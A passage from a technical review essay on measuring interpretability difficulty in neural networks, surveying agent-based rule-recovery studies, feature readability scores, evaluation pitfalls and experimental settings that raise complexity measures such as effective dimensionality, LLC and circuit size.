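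The rule is a decision tree that tests between one and four of these ten fields. A depth-1 rule might be to buy any car from 2010 or earlier. A depth-3 rule uses three fields but has seven tests, because the later tests can differ between branches. The other two scenarios, choosing a film and spotting policy violations, work the same way.

An agent then receives ten cars with the fine-tuned model's answers, plus the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule it infers from this information, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 more cars. The agent's accuracy is the share of those 90 cars on which its prediction matches the fine-tuned model's answer. Guessing gives about 50%.

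A tool adds little if one can simply ask a model for its reasons. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to give their true reasons, a third to give false ones and a third to give none. For the models trained to give no reasons, the average accuracy across the three scenarios was:

| Information added to the ten examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
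| None | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% |
| Relevance patching | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% |
| Gradients | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% |
| Logit lens | 94.6% | 82.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) entries | 94.1% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| Circuit tracer | 92.3% | 79.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% |

Gradients show how strongly a small change to each part of the input would shift the model between yes and no. Relevance patching refines the same idea. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into words, and the circuit tracer produces an attribution graph.

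Only the two gradient-based tools helped consistently, adding about 3 to 5 percentage points when the models gave no reasons or false ones. When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked better than using any tool and led to 81.8% accuracy. Asking models that gave false reasons led to 73.1%, below the 75.0% from the ten examples alone. Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the results, but it gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

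To find out why most of the tools failed, the researchers looked at the scores each tool gave to the fields in the car scenario. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores with relevance patching, but only 2% with the logit lens. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores came from which field it was. The logit lens therefore mostly shows that a field, such as the brand, is in the model's input, and shows little about whether that field affects the model's answer.

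Accuracy fell with depth for every tool, but much of the fall reflects how little ten examples reveal about a complicated rule. A depth-4 rule has 16 branches, and ten examples can't cover them all. Copying the answer for the most similar example gave 59.0% accuracy at depth 4, which beats every row in the table except relevance patching. The fall therefore doesn't show that networks with deeper rules were harder to interpret.

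Relevance patching, the best tool, did reveal more than its accuracy suggests. At depth 4, it raised the agent's F1 score for naming the right fields from 34% to 57%. (F1 penalises both missing fields and wrong ones.) But to predict the answers, the agent also needs the cut-off values and the answer at the end of each branch.

### Rules of the same depth can differ in difficulty

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reran the experiment on 80 of the car models, 20 at each depth. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have some behaviour so that they can test interpretability tools on it. Wang et al. suspected that such training damages models in ways that affect the tests.

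Agents were better at recovering the rules of models that scored higher on general knowledge and chat quality, but this doesn't show that more capable models are easier to interpret. The agent that saw only ten cars and the answers to them also did better on these models. Those answers followed the rule no matter how much else the model knew, so the model's general knowledge couldn't have helped that agent.

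The explanation was that some rules were simpler than their depth suggested. The answers at the ends of the branches were random, so some tests made no difference. One depth-3 rule amounted to buying any used car, and all nine methods in the study recovered it perfectly. Another depended on brand, seats and price, and the methods averaged 63% accuracy on it. Simple rules were easier to recover, and training the model on them did less damage to its general abilities.

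Wang, Bau and Wallace measured a rule's complexity by finding the highest accuracy any single-field rule could reach on the same 100 cars. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which they retrained each model and counted how often the default settings worked.

| Depth | Best single-field accuracy, average | Rules that one field reproduces exactly | Models retrained with default settings |
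|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Among rules of the same depth, those with a higher best single-field accuracy were much easier to recover. The rank correlation was 0.78 for agents using the circuit tracer and 0.76 for agents with no tool, so it mostly reflects that simple rules are easier to guess from examples. It isn't evidence that simple rules leave clearer circuits. The link between a model's general abilities and rule recovery disappeared after allowing for best single-field accuracy.

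Repeated runs on the same model can also give different answers. Wang, Bau and Wallace ran the relevance-patching agent five times on each of two models. The first model's rule was to buy any car from 2010 or earlier, and all five runs found it. The second model followed a depth-3 rule based on fuel economy, interior and horsepower. No run recovered this rule, and the accuracies were 76%, 87%, 47%, 57% and 77%. The 87% run gave a rule that left out horsepower and used price, which the true rule ignores, so an agent can predict a model fairly well from a wrong explanation.

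The retraining test used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Retraining succeeded if the model reached at least 95% accuracy on new cars. With the default settings, success was much less likely for depth-4 rules. This result doesn't depend on an agent's guesses. It may mean that deeper rules require larger or more precise changes to the weights. Measuring the local learning coefficient (LLC) or the description length of the weights could test this, but neither study seems to have done so.

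Retraining, with different settings for the models that needed them, produced 80 pairs of networks that follow the same rule, so the rule's complexity can't explain differences within a pair. When agents used the logit lens, rule recovery improved most in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had improved most. Changes in these abilities and in the naturalness of the models' outputs and activations explained 25% of the variation, beyond the effect of depth. The link was weaker for the circuit tracer and depended on individual models, and the other methods showed no reliable link. A particular tool can therefore work better on one network than on another with the same behaviour.

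These pairs would be well suited to testing the five measures. A researcher could check whether agents recover the rule less often from the network with the higher LLC or feature count. Neither study seems to report any of the five measures for these models, though both ran SAEs and a circuit tracer on them.

### Scores for single features

In an early large test of single features, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023) recruited more than 1,900 people online to interpret 767 units (neurons or image filters) from nine vision models. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to pick which of two new images activated it more.

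Units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more images, even though larger networks have more room to store features without superposition. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images. With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest designs scored a little lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Accuracy dropped sharply when the two new images differed less in how strongly they activated the unit, so 80% overstates how well people understood the units.

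The study by Zimmermann and colleagues gives no reason to think that a network's size predicts how readable its units are. The study didn't measure superposition, so it doesn't test feature counts. Zimmermann and colleagues published more than 130,000 responses from participants to help others build automated scores. Many later studies used a language model instead of participants, as Heap and colleagues did for dictionary entries.

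A high automated score means the description predicts when an entry fires, but not necessarily what the entry does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared the two using 90 SAEs trained on three language models. To test what an entry does, they added its direction to the model's activations while the model wrote. Strengthening an entry for cake, for example, should make the model write about cake. Another language model judged whether the text contained the concept, followed the user's instructions and read well.

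SAEs with more readable entries were somewhat better for steering the model. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with more readable entries was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When Wang, Hu and colleagues kept only the entries with the largest effect on the model's next-word predictions, the correlation was about zero.

The correlation also depended on how many entries were active per token. It was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active entries and 0.18 for those with about 160. With 520 and 820 it was slightly negative, though not distinguishable from zero. Descriptions may be a better guide to what an entry does when few others are active, but there were only 15 SAEs at each level. The experimenters also chose the number of active entries, so this isn't evidence about networks that differ in complexity.

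### Can we trust an agent's score?

An agent's success is a poor measure of difficulty if the agent already knows the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. They gave it the components of six published circuits and let it run experiments to find out what each component does. Another language model then compared Claude's descriptions with the published ones.

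The agent seemed to do well, but it had memorised at least one of the circuits, the one GPT-2 uses to work out who receives something. When asked directly, the agent could list that circuit's components and their roles without running any experiments. A famous circuit can therefore look easier to interpret than an equally complex one that nobody has written about.

The agent did much worse when scrambled values made up more than 70% of its experimental results, so memory doesn't fully explain its performance. With less scrambling, its performance hardly changed. It may have been using its memory in those cases, or recovering the pattern despite the noise.

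The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. One attention head in Pythia-160M was labeled as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head correctly could lose marks. The agent didn't reliably score higher when it designed its own experiments than when it was given a fixed set of results, and scores varied a lot between runs.

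They propose a way to score explanations without comparing them to published ones. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good explanation should group together heads that can replace each other. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the groupings from the original papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings mostly scored in between. In four of the five circuits tested, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones.

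These scores allow a rough check of whether the agent does worse on larger circuits. Its worst average, −0.13, was for the largest circuit, which has 64 heads. Its averages for the other four, with 8 to 27 heads, were between −0.02 and 0.07 and showed no clear trend with size. The largest circuit was also the only one from a 7-billion-parameter model, so something else about that model could explain the low average.

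An interpretability method can also produce explanations when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper gives a similar example in which a probe used the activations of BERT, a language model, with random weights to classify film reviews as positive or negative with better-than-chance accuracy. The readable SAE entries that Heap and colleagues got from random transformers are another example.

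The paper recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test. If the trained network were no different from the copies, its chance of getting the highest of the 21 scores would be 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

This comparison doesn't help when a network has several incompatible explanations that fit equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found for their XOR networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper problem, and the same problem affects measures of difficulty. When a network has many redundant parts, it can be easy to find an explanation that works but hard to establish which one is right. An agent may then succeed quickly on a complex network, so a test of difficulty should also measure whether repeated runs reach the same explanation.

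### The evidence for each measure

Direct evidence would require computing a measure on several networks and separately testing how hard each one is to interpret. Nobody seems to have done this for any of the five measures.

There isn't even indirect evidence that a network with higher effective dimensionality is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues showed that effective dimensionality rises when sentences contain more free choices, but they didn't test whether the models were harder to interpret on those sentences. The toy network is a reason to doubt the link, because five overlapping features take longer to explain than two but don't add any dimensions.

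There is also no evidence that a higher LLC means a network is harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues found that components with higher LLC estimates tended to matter more for a task, but an important component can be easy to explain.

The evidence that a higher feature count makes a network harder to interpret is indirect and weak. A larger dictionary gives people more features to read about, and feature descriptions seem less useful for steering when many features fire at once. But the number of features doesn't determine how clear they are, so a thousand obvious features could take less work to understand than fifty obscure ones.

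Description length has better indirect support, but only as a measure of the rule that a network follows. The depth-3 rule that simplifies to buying used cars takes about 4.3 bits to state, with 3.3 to name one field out of ten and 1 to say which value means yes. The rule that depends on brand, seats and price takes at least 15 bits, with 6.9 to choose three fields and 8 for the answers at the ends of its eight branches. The order of the tests and the cut-off values would add more. Agents recovered the shorter rule perfectly and struggled with the longer one, and the correlations across all 80 models are consistent with this. None of this shows that a longer description of the activations or weights makes a network harder to interpret, because networks can follow the same rule and still differ inside. The two skull networks follow exactly the same rule, but one looks far messier inside than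 the other.

The evidence on circuit size is also indirect, except in studies that define difficulty as circuit size. The agent grouped the 64-head circuit poorly, which fits the idea that larger circuits are harder to explain. The idea also fits studies cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which suggest that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. If so, difficulty may rise steeply once a circuit has more parts than that. But circuits of the same size can differ in difficulty, since one may combine two mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit did.

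## Which measures can an experimenter raise on purpose?

To test whether a measure tracks interpretability difficulty, researchers need networks that differ in complexity by a known amount. Existing networks usually differ in many other ways too, so it is better to create the difference with a dial, a setting that the experimenter changes. Many dials exist, but for most of them, experiments have shown an effect on only one of the five measures.

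### What makes a good dial

Researchers can set some quantities directly. If they write a network's weights themselves, or force it to compute in a prescribed way, they know the size of its circuit before they measure it. More often, they change the task or the training and see how the network responds, and the response may differ from what they intended. When they compare one network at two points in training, they manipulate nothing, so the correlation between feature counts and the local learning coefficient (LLC) during grokking was only observational.

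An experimenter should vary a property whose true value is known, such as the number of features in the data, and compare the measure with it. Each increase in that property should move the measure in the same direction, while the network's performance and capacity stay fixed. If accuracy drops as the task gets harder, the feature count may be low only because the network has learned less. If the network gets bigger, the local learning coefficient (LLC) may rise because there are more weights to constrain.

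It can be hard to hold both interference and capacity constant. Suppose we double the number of features in the toy network to ten but keep two neurons. The directions are now 36 degrees apart, and a feature with value 1 produces a false signal of 0.81 for each neighbour, up from 0.31. Adding neurons would reduce the interference but change the capacity. The practical solution is to use one network size throughout, large enough for the highest setting.

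### Features and programs

Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stored two, four and then five features as the features became rarer. Bereska and colleagues note that the number of effective features in such networks can range from the number of neurons to the number of features in the data. The ground truth is known here, but performance isn't held constant, because a network that stores only two features can't reconstruct the other three.

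Multi-task sparse parity, the bit-counting task in which a signal picks one group of bits, is closer to a real computation. The number of groups would be a natural quantity to raise, because each group adds a calculation that only some inputs require. Bereska and colleagues always used three groups, so their results don't show how the feature count changes with the number of groups.

An experimenter can control a circuit more directly through program size. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so every step of the computation is known. A longer program should give a larger circuit. The compiler will probably never produce a full language model, and its networks differ from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the compiled networks' weights and activations are zero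 and that none of their features are in superposition.

The size of a compiled network is also a poor guide to how many features its task needs. The compiled program for reversing a sequence uses 45 dimensions, but Bereska and colleagues found only about 12 effective features for that task. As they compressed the network's activations, features per neuron rose from about 0.3 to 1, then stopped rising before the network failed. They tested only one other program, for sorting, and two programs are too few to show whether feature counts rise with program size.

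Gupta and colleagues train more realistic networks that still have a known circuit. They assign each step of a program to an attention head or MLP in a new transformer. During training, they run the program and the transformer on one input, but in both they replace the result of one step with its value on another input. The loss penalises the transformer if its output then differs from the program's. Components with no assigned step could still affect the output, so the researchers also swap those components' activations and penalise any resulting change.

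InterpBench contains 86 transformers with known circuits, 85 based on compiled programs and one based on GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects. The experimenter can set the number of attention heads and MLPs in a circuit, but not the number of neurons, since an MLP could carry out its step with three neurons or thirty. Each model also performs only one task, which gives it too few features for superposition. The collection is therefore better for testing methods that search for circuits than methods that count features.

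### Hidden states

A hidden Markov model generates tokens while moving between hidden states. The current state determines the probability of each combination of next token and next state. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be certain of the state, but can keep a list η of the probability of each one. After token x, the list becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three states, two probabilities determine the third, so an ideal predictor has to track at most two dimensions.

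In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on tokens from a three-state model whose lists form a fractal inside a triangle. They used linear regression to look for the lists in the last layer's activations, which have 64 numbers each. A two-dimensional projection closely reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the lists among the inputs, the fractal disappeared.

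Their second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. Its lists need four dimensions, and they found the lists only by combining activations from all the layers. The last layer only has to predict the next bit, and different lists can lead to the same prediction. An experimenter who measured only that layer could wrongly conclude that a change in the hidden states had no effect.

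A projection shows that the lists are present in the activations, but not how many dimensions the activations occupy in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) measured this total in a network trained on a stream of tokens that combined five independent processes, each needing two dimensions. Tracking the processes separately takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, 11 dimensions covered 95% of the variance. Networks up to four times as wide gave similar results, so the small number wasn't due to limited width.

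In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues varied the number of processes by simulating two to five agents that pass messages along, as in the game of telephone. They trained five transformers for each number of agents. For three or more agents, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance was within one of the prediction for tracking each agent separately. Tracking every combination would take 19, 52 and 124 components for three, four and five agents, which is between 2.5 and 11 times as many. This is strong evidence that experimenters can raise this measure on purpose by adding agents, because the ground truth is known and the results hardly varied between seeds. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't count features in superposition.

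In a separate experiment with two agents, they also raised the dimension by removing one agent's outputs from the tokens. An ideal predictor can then no longer track the agents separately, and the dimension it needs rises from 8 to about 22. The average number of components in the trained networks rose from 16 to 27, with an increase in all ten comparisons. The theory predicted the direction of the change better than its size. Removing information from the training data can therefore make a representation more complex, even though the process that generates the data stays the same.

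### Depth of composition

The random hierarchy model uses an artificial grammar to imitate how language and images are built from parts made of smaller parts. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) start from a class label and replace it with a group of s high-level features, chosen from m equivalent groups. They replace each of these features with a group of lower-level ones in the same way, and repeat this for L levels. The network receives only the lowest-level features as input and must recover the label.

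The depth L is an appealing dial, but the amount of data needed grows quickly with it. For a deep network, Cagnetta and colleagues found that the number of training examples needed is about

P\* = n_c mᴸ

where n_c is the number of classes. With eight classes and eight equivalent groups, this is 512 examples for two levels and 4,096 for three. A network trained on 2,000 examples should therefore learn the two-level task but not the three-level one, and comparing the two would confuse depth with failure to learn.

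To test this inside the network, they replaced groups of low-level features with equivalent groups and measured how much the second layer's activations changed. The layer became insensitive to these swaps only when the number of training examples reached about P\*. This insensitivity is a useful check that a network has learned the hierarchy, though it isn't one of the five measures.

The network must also be deep enough. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) cites a conjecture that the data requirement grows like mᴸ for a deep network but like m to the power sᴸ for a shallow one. With m = 8 and s = 2, going from two levels to three raises the shallow network's figure from 4,096 to 16.8 million. Cagnetta and colleagues gave their convolutional networks (a common design for images) one more layer than the task had levels, so capacity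 rose with the number of levels. Using one network deep enough for the most levels tested would avoid this. Adding levels also lengthens the input, which contains sᴸ features. Comparing two levels of groups of four with four levels of pairs would keep the input at 16 features, but it would change the group size.

Changing sentence structure can also raise a measure. Lee and colleagues raised the intrinsic dimension of language-model activations by using sentences in which more parts could be chosen freely.

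### Harder tasks and the LLC

Lakkapragada tested how the LLC responds to difficulty by fitting polynomials of 20 different degrees between 1 and 1,000. But a polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and its LLC should be half that number however hard the data are to fit. Changing the degree therefore changes the model's capacity rather than the difficulty of the data. Polynomials also have no hidden layers, so they have no internal representations to measure. Each fit used only 500 data points, which can constrain at most 500 coefficients, so the LLC of the training loss can't exceed 250. The theoretical value for degree 1,000 is about 500, so the small dataset may be one reason the estimates were too low.

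An informal experiment, *Estimating effective dimensionality of MNIST models*, has better controls. It estimated the LLC, which its title calls "effective dimensionality", for networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, starting with only 0 and 1 and adding one digit at a time up to all ten. A fully connected network and a convolutional one each had about 120,000 parameters, and every version used the same number of training images. Averaged over five runs, the estimated LLC rose roughly linearly with the number of labels. It was usually lower for the convolutional network, whose architecture already suits images.

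Network size and the total number of images were fixed, but the rise in the local learning coefficient (LLC) has other possible explanations. Each digit had only a fifth as many examples in the ten-label task as in the two-label task. The output layer also had to distinguish more labels, which could raise the LLC without any change in the hidden layers. The estimates depended on the sampling settings as well, and bad settings produced negative or very high values.

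### Reducing weights to their signs

In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues varied task difficulty without changing the number of labels. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart. An easy pair was 0 and 7, which look very different, and a hard pair was 7 and 9, which look similar. They then binarised the weights, replacing each with +1 or −1 according to its sign, without retraining.

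Before binarisation, accuracy was above 98% for every digit. Binarisation barely changed it for some pairs, such as 0 and 3, but reduced it to about 50%, no better than guessing, for others, such as 1 and 7. Networks with 32 or 128 hidden neurons showed similar trends. Width and accuracy were therefore well controlled, and the difference between tasks appeared only when the researchers binarised the weights.

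The collapse in accuracy after binarisation shows that one particular code fails on hard tasks, but it doesn't establish that harder tasks need weights with a longer description. When Jankowski and colleagues removed the smallest weights before binarising, the accuracy of the hard-pair network recovered sharply, and at some levels of pruning it exceeded that of the full-precision network with the same weights removed. Binarisation makes tiny weights as large as the important ones, which may do more damage than the loss of precision. A code with three values, −1, 0 and +1, needs at most 1.6 bits per weight and could preserve much of what the one-bit code destroys. A fuller test would find the shortest code that preserves accuracy.

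### Changing the training instead of the task

Dropout switches off a random fraction of neurons at each training step. Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on the bit-counting task, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. The number of effective features fell steadily, by up to half, as the rate rose, and narrow networks were more sensitive than wide ones. The researchers suggest that networks spread each feature over several neurons to protect it, which leaves room for fewer features. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may have failed to learn some of the missing features. If the researchers' explanation is right, individual neurons could also become harder to interpret as the count falls.

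Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, in which case adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with 2 to 10 classes and a wide range of widths. They set the maximum alteration, ε, to 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and fitted a line to the number of effective features against ε. They divided the line's slope by the count at ε = 0, so a result of −2 means 60% fewer effective features at ε = 0.3.

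The count rose by up to 100% in two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. The slope dropped by 0.745 (± 0.122) with each step in the number of classes, from two to three, five and ten. In networks with one hidden layer, it rose by 0.220 (± 0.037) for each unit increase in the logarithm of width. The narrowest networks lost features at every number of classes, while the widest gained them even with ten. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks add defensive features when they have spare capacity and prune features when they don't.

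For ResNet-18, a deeper network, the slope rose by 31 per unit of log width and approached 80 in the widest version. At ε = 0.3, a slope of 80 would mean 25 times as many features, but the largest increase reported for a layer was fourfold. The alterations used for ResNet-18 were presumably much smaller, so its slopes aren't comparable with the others.

Adversarial training is an unreliable way to raise the count, even for a fixed task. With three classes, mild adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also used the same sparsity penalty throughout, so a change in activation size alone could have shifted the count.

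Other training settings have more consistent effects. Weight-sparse training made circuits smaller in Gao and colleagues' transformers, and higher learning rates lowered the estimated LLC in Lau and colleagues' image classifier.

### Shortcuts, spare capacity and early stopping

A network may solve a harder-looking task with a simple rule. In the car-buying experiments, one depth-3 decision tree amounted to buying any used car. Experimenters can look for the simplest rule that fits the data, then test the network on inputs where that rule and the intended one give different answers.

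A wide network may handle an extra task with spare neurons, while a narrow one has to reorganise. The wide network may also keep features it doesn't need at the easy settings, which would hide an increase at the hard ones. Training on more logic gates at once, for example, reduced the number of possible explanations per gate only up to four gates. Repeating an experiment at several widths would reveal these effects.

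Stopping training too early can hide an effect. In a 2026 study, Shai and colleagues replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so tracking the five processes separately loses information. At every noise level, the networks first dropped to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, they later expanded to more dimensions, which improved their predictions. Anyone who stopped at the first plateau would have wrongly concluded that noise had no effect on dimension. Training should therefore continue until both the loss and the measure settle.

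### New networks or one growing task?

The experiments with agents, digit labels and polynomials trained a new network for each setting. An experimenter could instead train one network on an easy task and add to the task in stages. The network then serves as its own baseline, so differences between random starting weights don't affect the comparison.

The drawback is that earlier stages can influence the result. A toy network that has stored four features in two opposite pairs must move several of them to make room for a fifth. If training gets stuck partway, the final representation will differ from that of a network trained on all five from the start. The paired networks with different training histories still differed inside after the same further training, which is some evidence that history matters. The two skull networks also had different histories, but they differed in learning method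 too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of staged growth.

A fair test needs two comparison groups. One trains on the final task from the start, for the same total number of steps. The other trains only on the easy task for the same number of steps, which shows how much the measures change through extra training alone.

Varying the prompt avoids retraining. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave pretrained language models sequences from hidden Markov models and recovered the probabilities of the hidden states from the language models' activations. Researchers could generate prompts from hidden Markov models with increasing numbers of hidden states while keeping the language model's weights fixed. This would work for measures of activations, but not for the description length of the weights, which couldn't change.

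### A design that takes all five measures

Hidden processes are a good choice for a full experiment because theory predicts the dimension. An experimenter can run five independent three-state processes, each of which emits one of three symbols at each step, and combine the five symbols into one of 243 tokens. The experimenter varies k, the number of processes with memory, from 1 to 5, and the other processes emit symbols at random. Vocabulary, sequence length and network size stay the same as k changes, while an ideal predictor must track 2k dimensions.

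Raw accuracy can't stay the same, because nobody can predict the random symbols. Instead, each network trains until it achieves, say, 98% of the ideal predictor's improvement over random guessing, and then continues until the measures settle. With ten seeds for each setting and two widths, this takes 100 networks. The predictions are:

- The effective dimensionality of the last layer should be close to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.
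- The number of effective features should rise. Each network needs several SAEs with the same settings, trained on activations rescaled to the same average length. The exact count will depend on the dictionary, because the probabilities for each process fill a triangle instead of lying along a few directions.
- The description length of the activations should rise roughly in proportion to k, because the bits for independent processes add up.
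- The LLC should rise if tracking more processes constrains more weights, but no formula predicts by how much. The result should hold across a range of sampling settings.
- The circuit for the whole task should grow. The circuit for predicting the first process alone should stay the same size if the network keeps the processes apart.

A measure expected to rise with k succeeds if its median over seeds increases at each of the four steps, at both widths, by more than the typical spread between seeds. Copies with random weights should show no such rise. The five medians of a measure unrelated to k would still be in ascending order at a given width once in 120 tries. If the dimension follows 2k but the LLC stays flat, the LLC estimator may have failed, or the extra processes may not constrain more weights. Testing the estimator on linear networks with known LLCs would help distinguish between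 these explanations.

The same networks could then go to people or automated agents, to see whether the ones with higher scores really are harder to predict.

In the table below, "shown" means an experiment found the response, "expected" means a calculation or argument predicts it, and "unknown" means there is no good reason to predict a direction. Description length refers to activations unless the table mentions weights.

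| Dial | Effective dimensionality | Effective features | Description length | LLC | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer features in a toy network | expected: same | shown: rises | expected: falls | unknown | expected: rises |
| Larger compiled program | unknown | unknown | expected: rises (weights) | unknown | rises by construction |
| More hidden processes | shown: rises | expected: rises | expected: rises | expected: rises | expected: rises |
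| Hiding one agent's outputs | shown: rises | unknown | expected: rises | unknown | unknown |
| Deeper hierarchy | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | expected: rises |
| More free choices in sentences | shown: rises | unknown | expected: rises | unknown | unknown |
| More digit labels | unknown | unknown | unknown | shown: rises (informal) | unknown |
| More similar image pairs | unknown | unknown | expected: rises (weights) | unknown | unknown |
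| More dropout | unknown | shown: falls | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Stronger adversarial training | unknown | shown: rises or falls | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Sparser weights | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | shown: falls |
| Higher learning rate | unknown | unknown | unknown | shown: falls | unknown |
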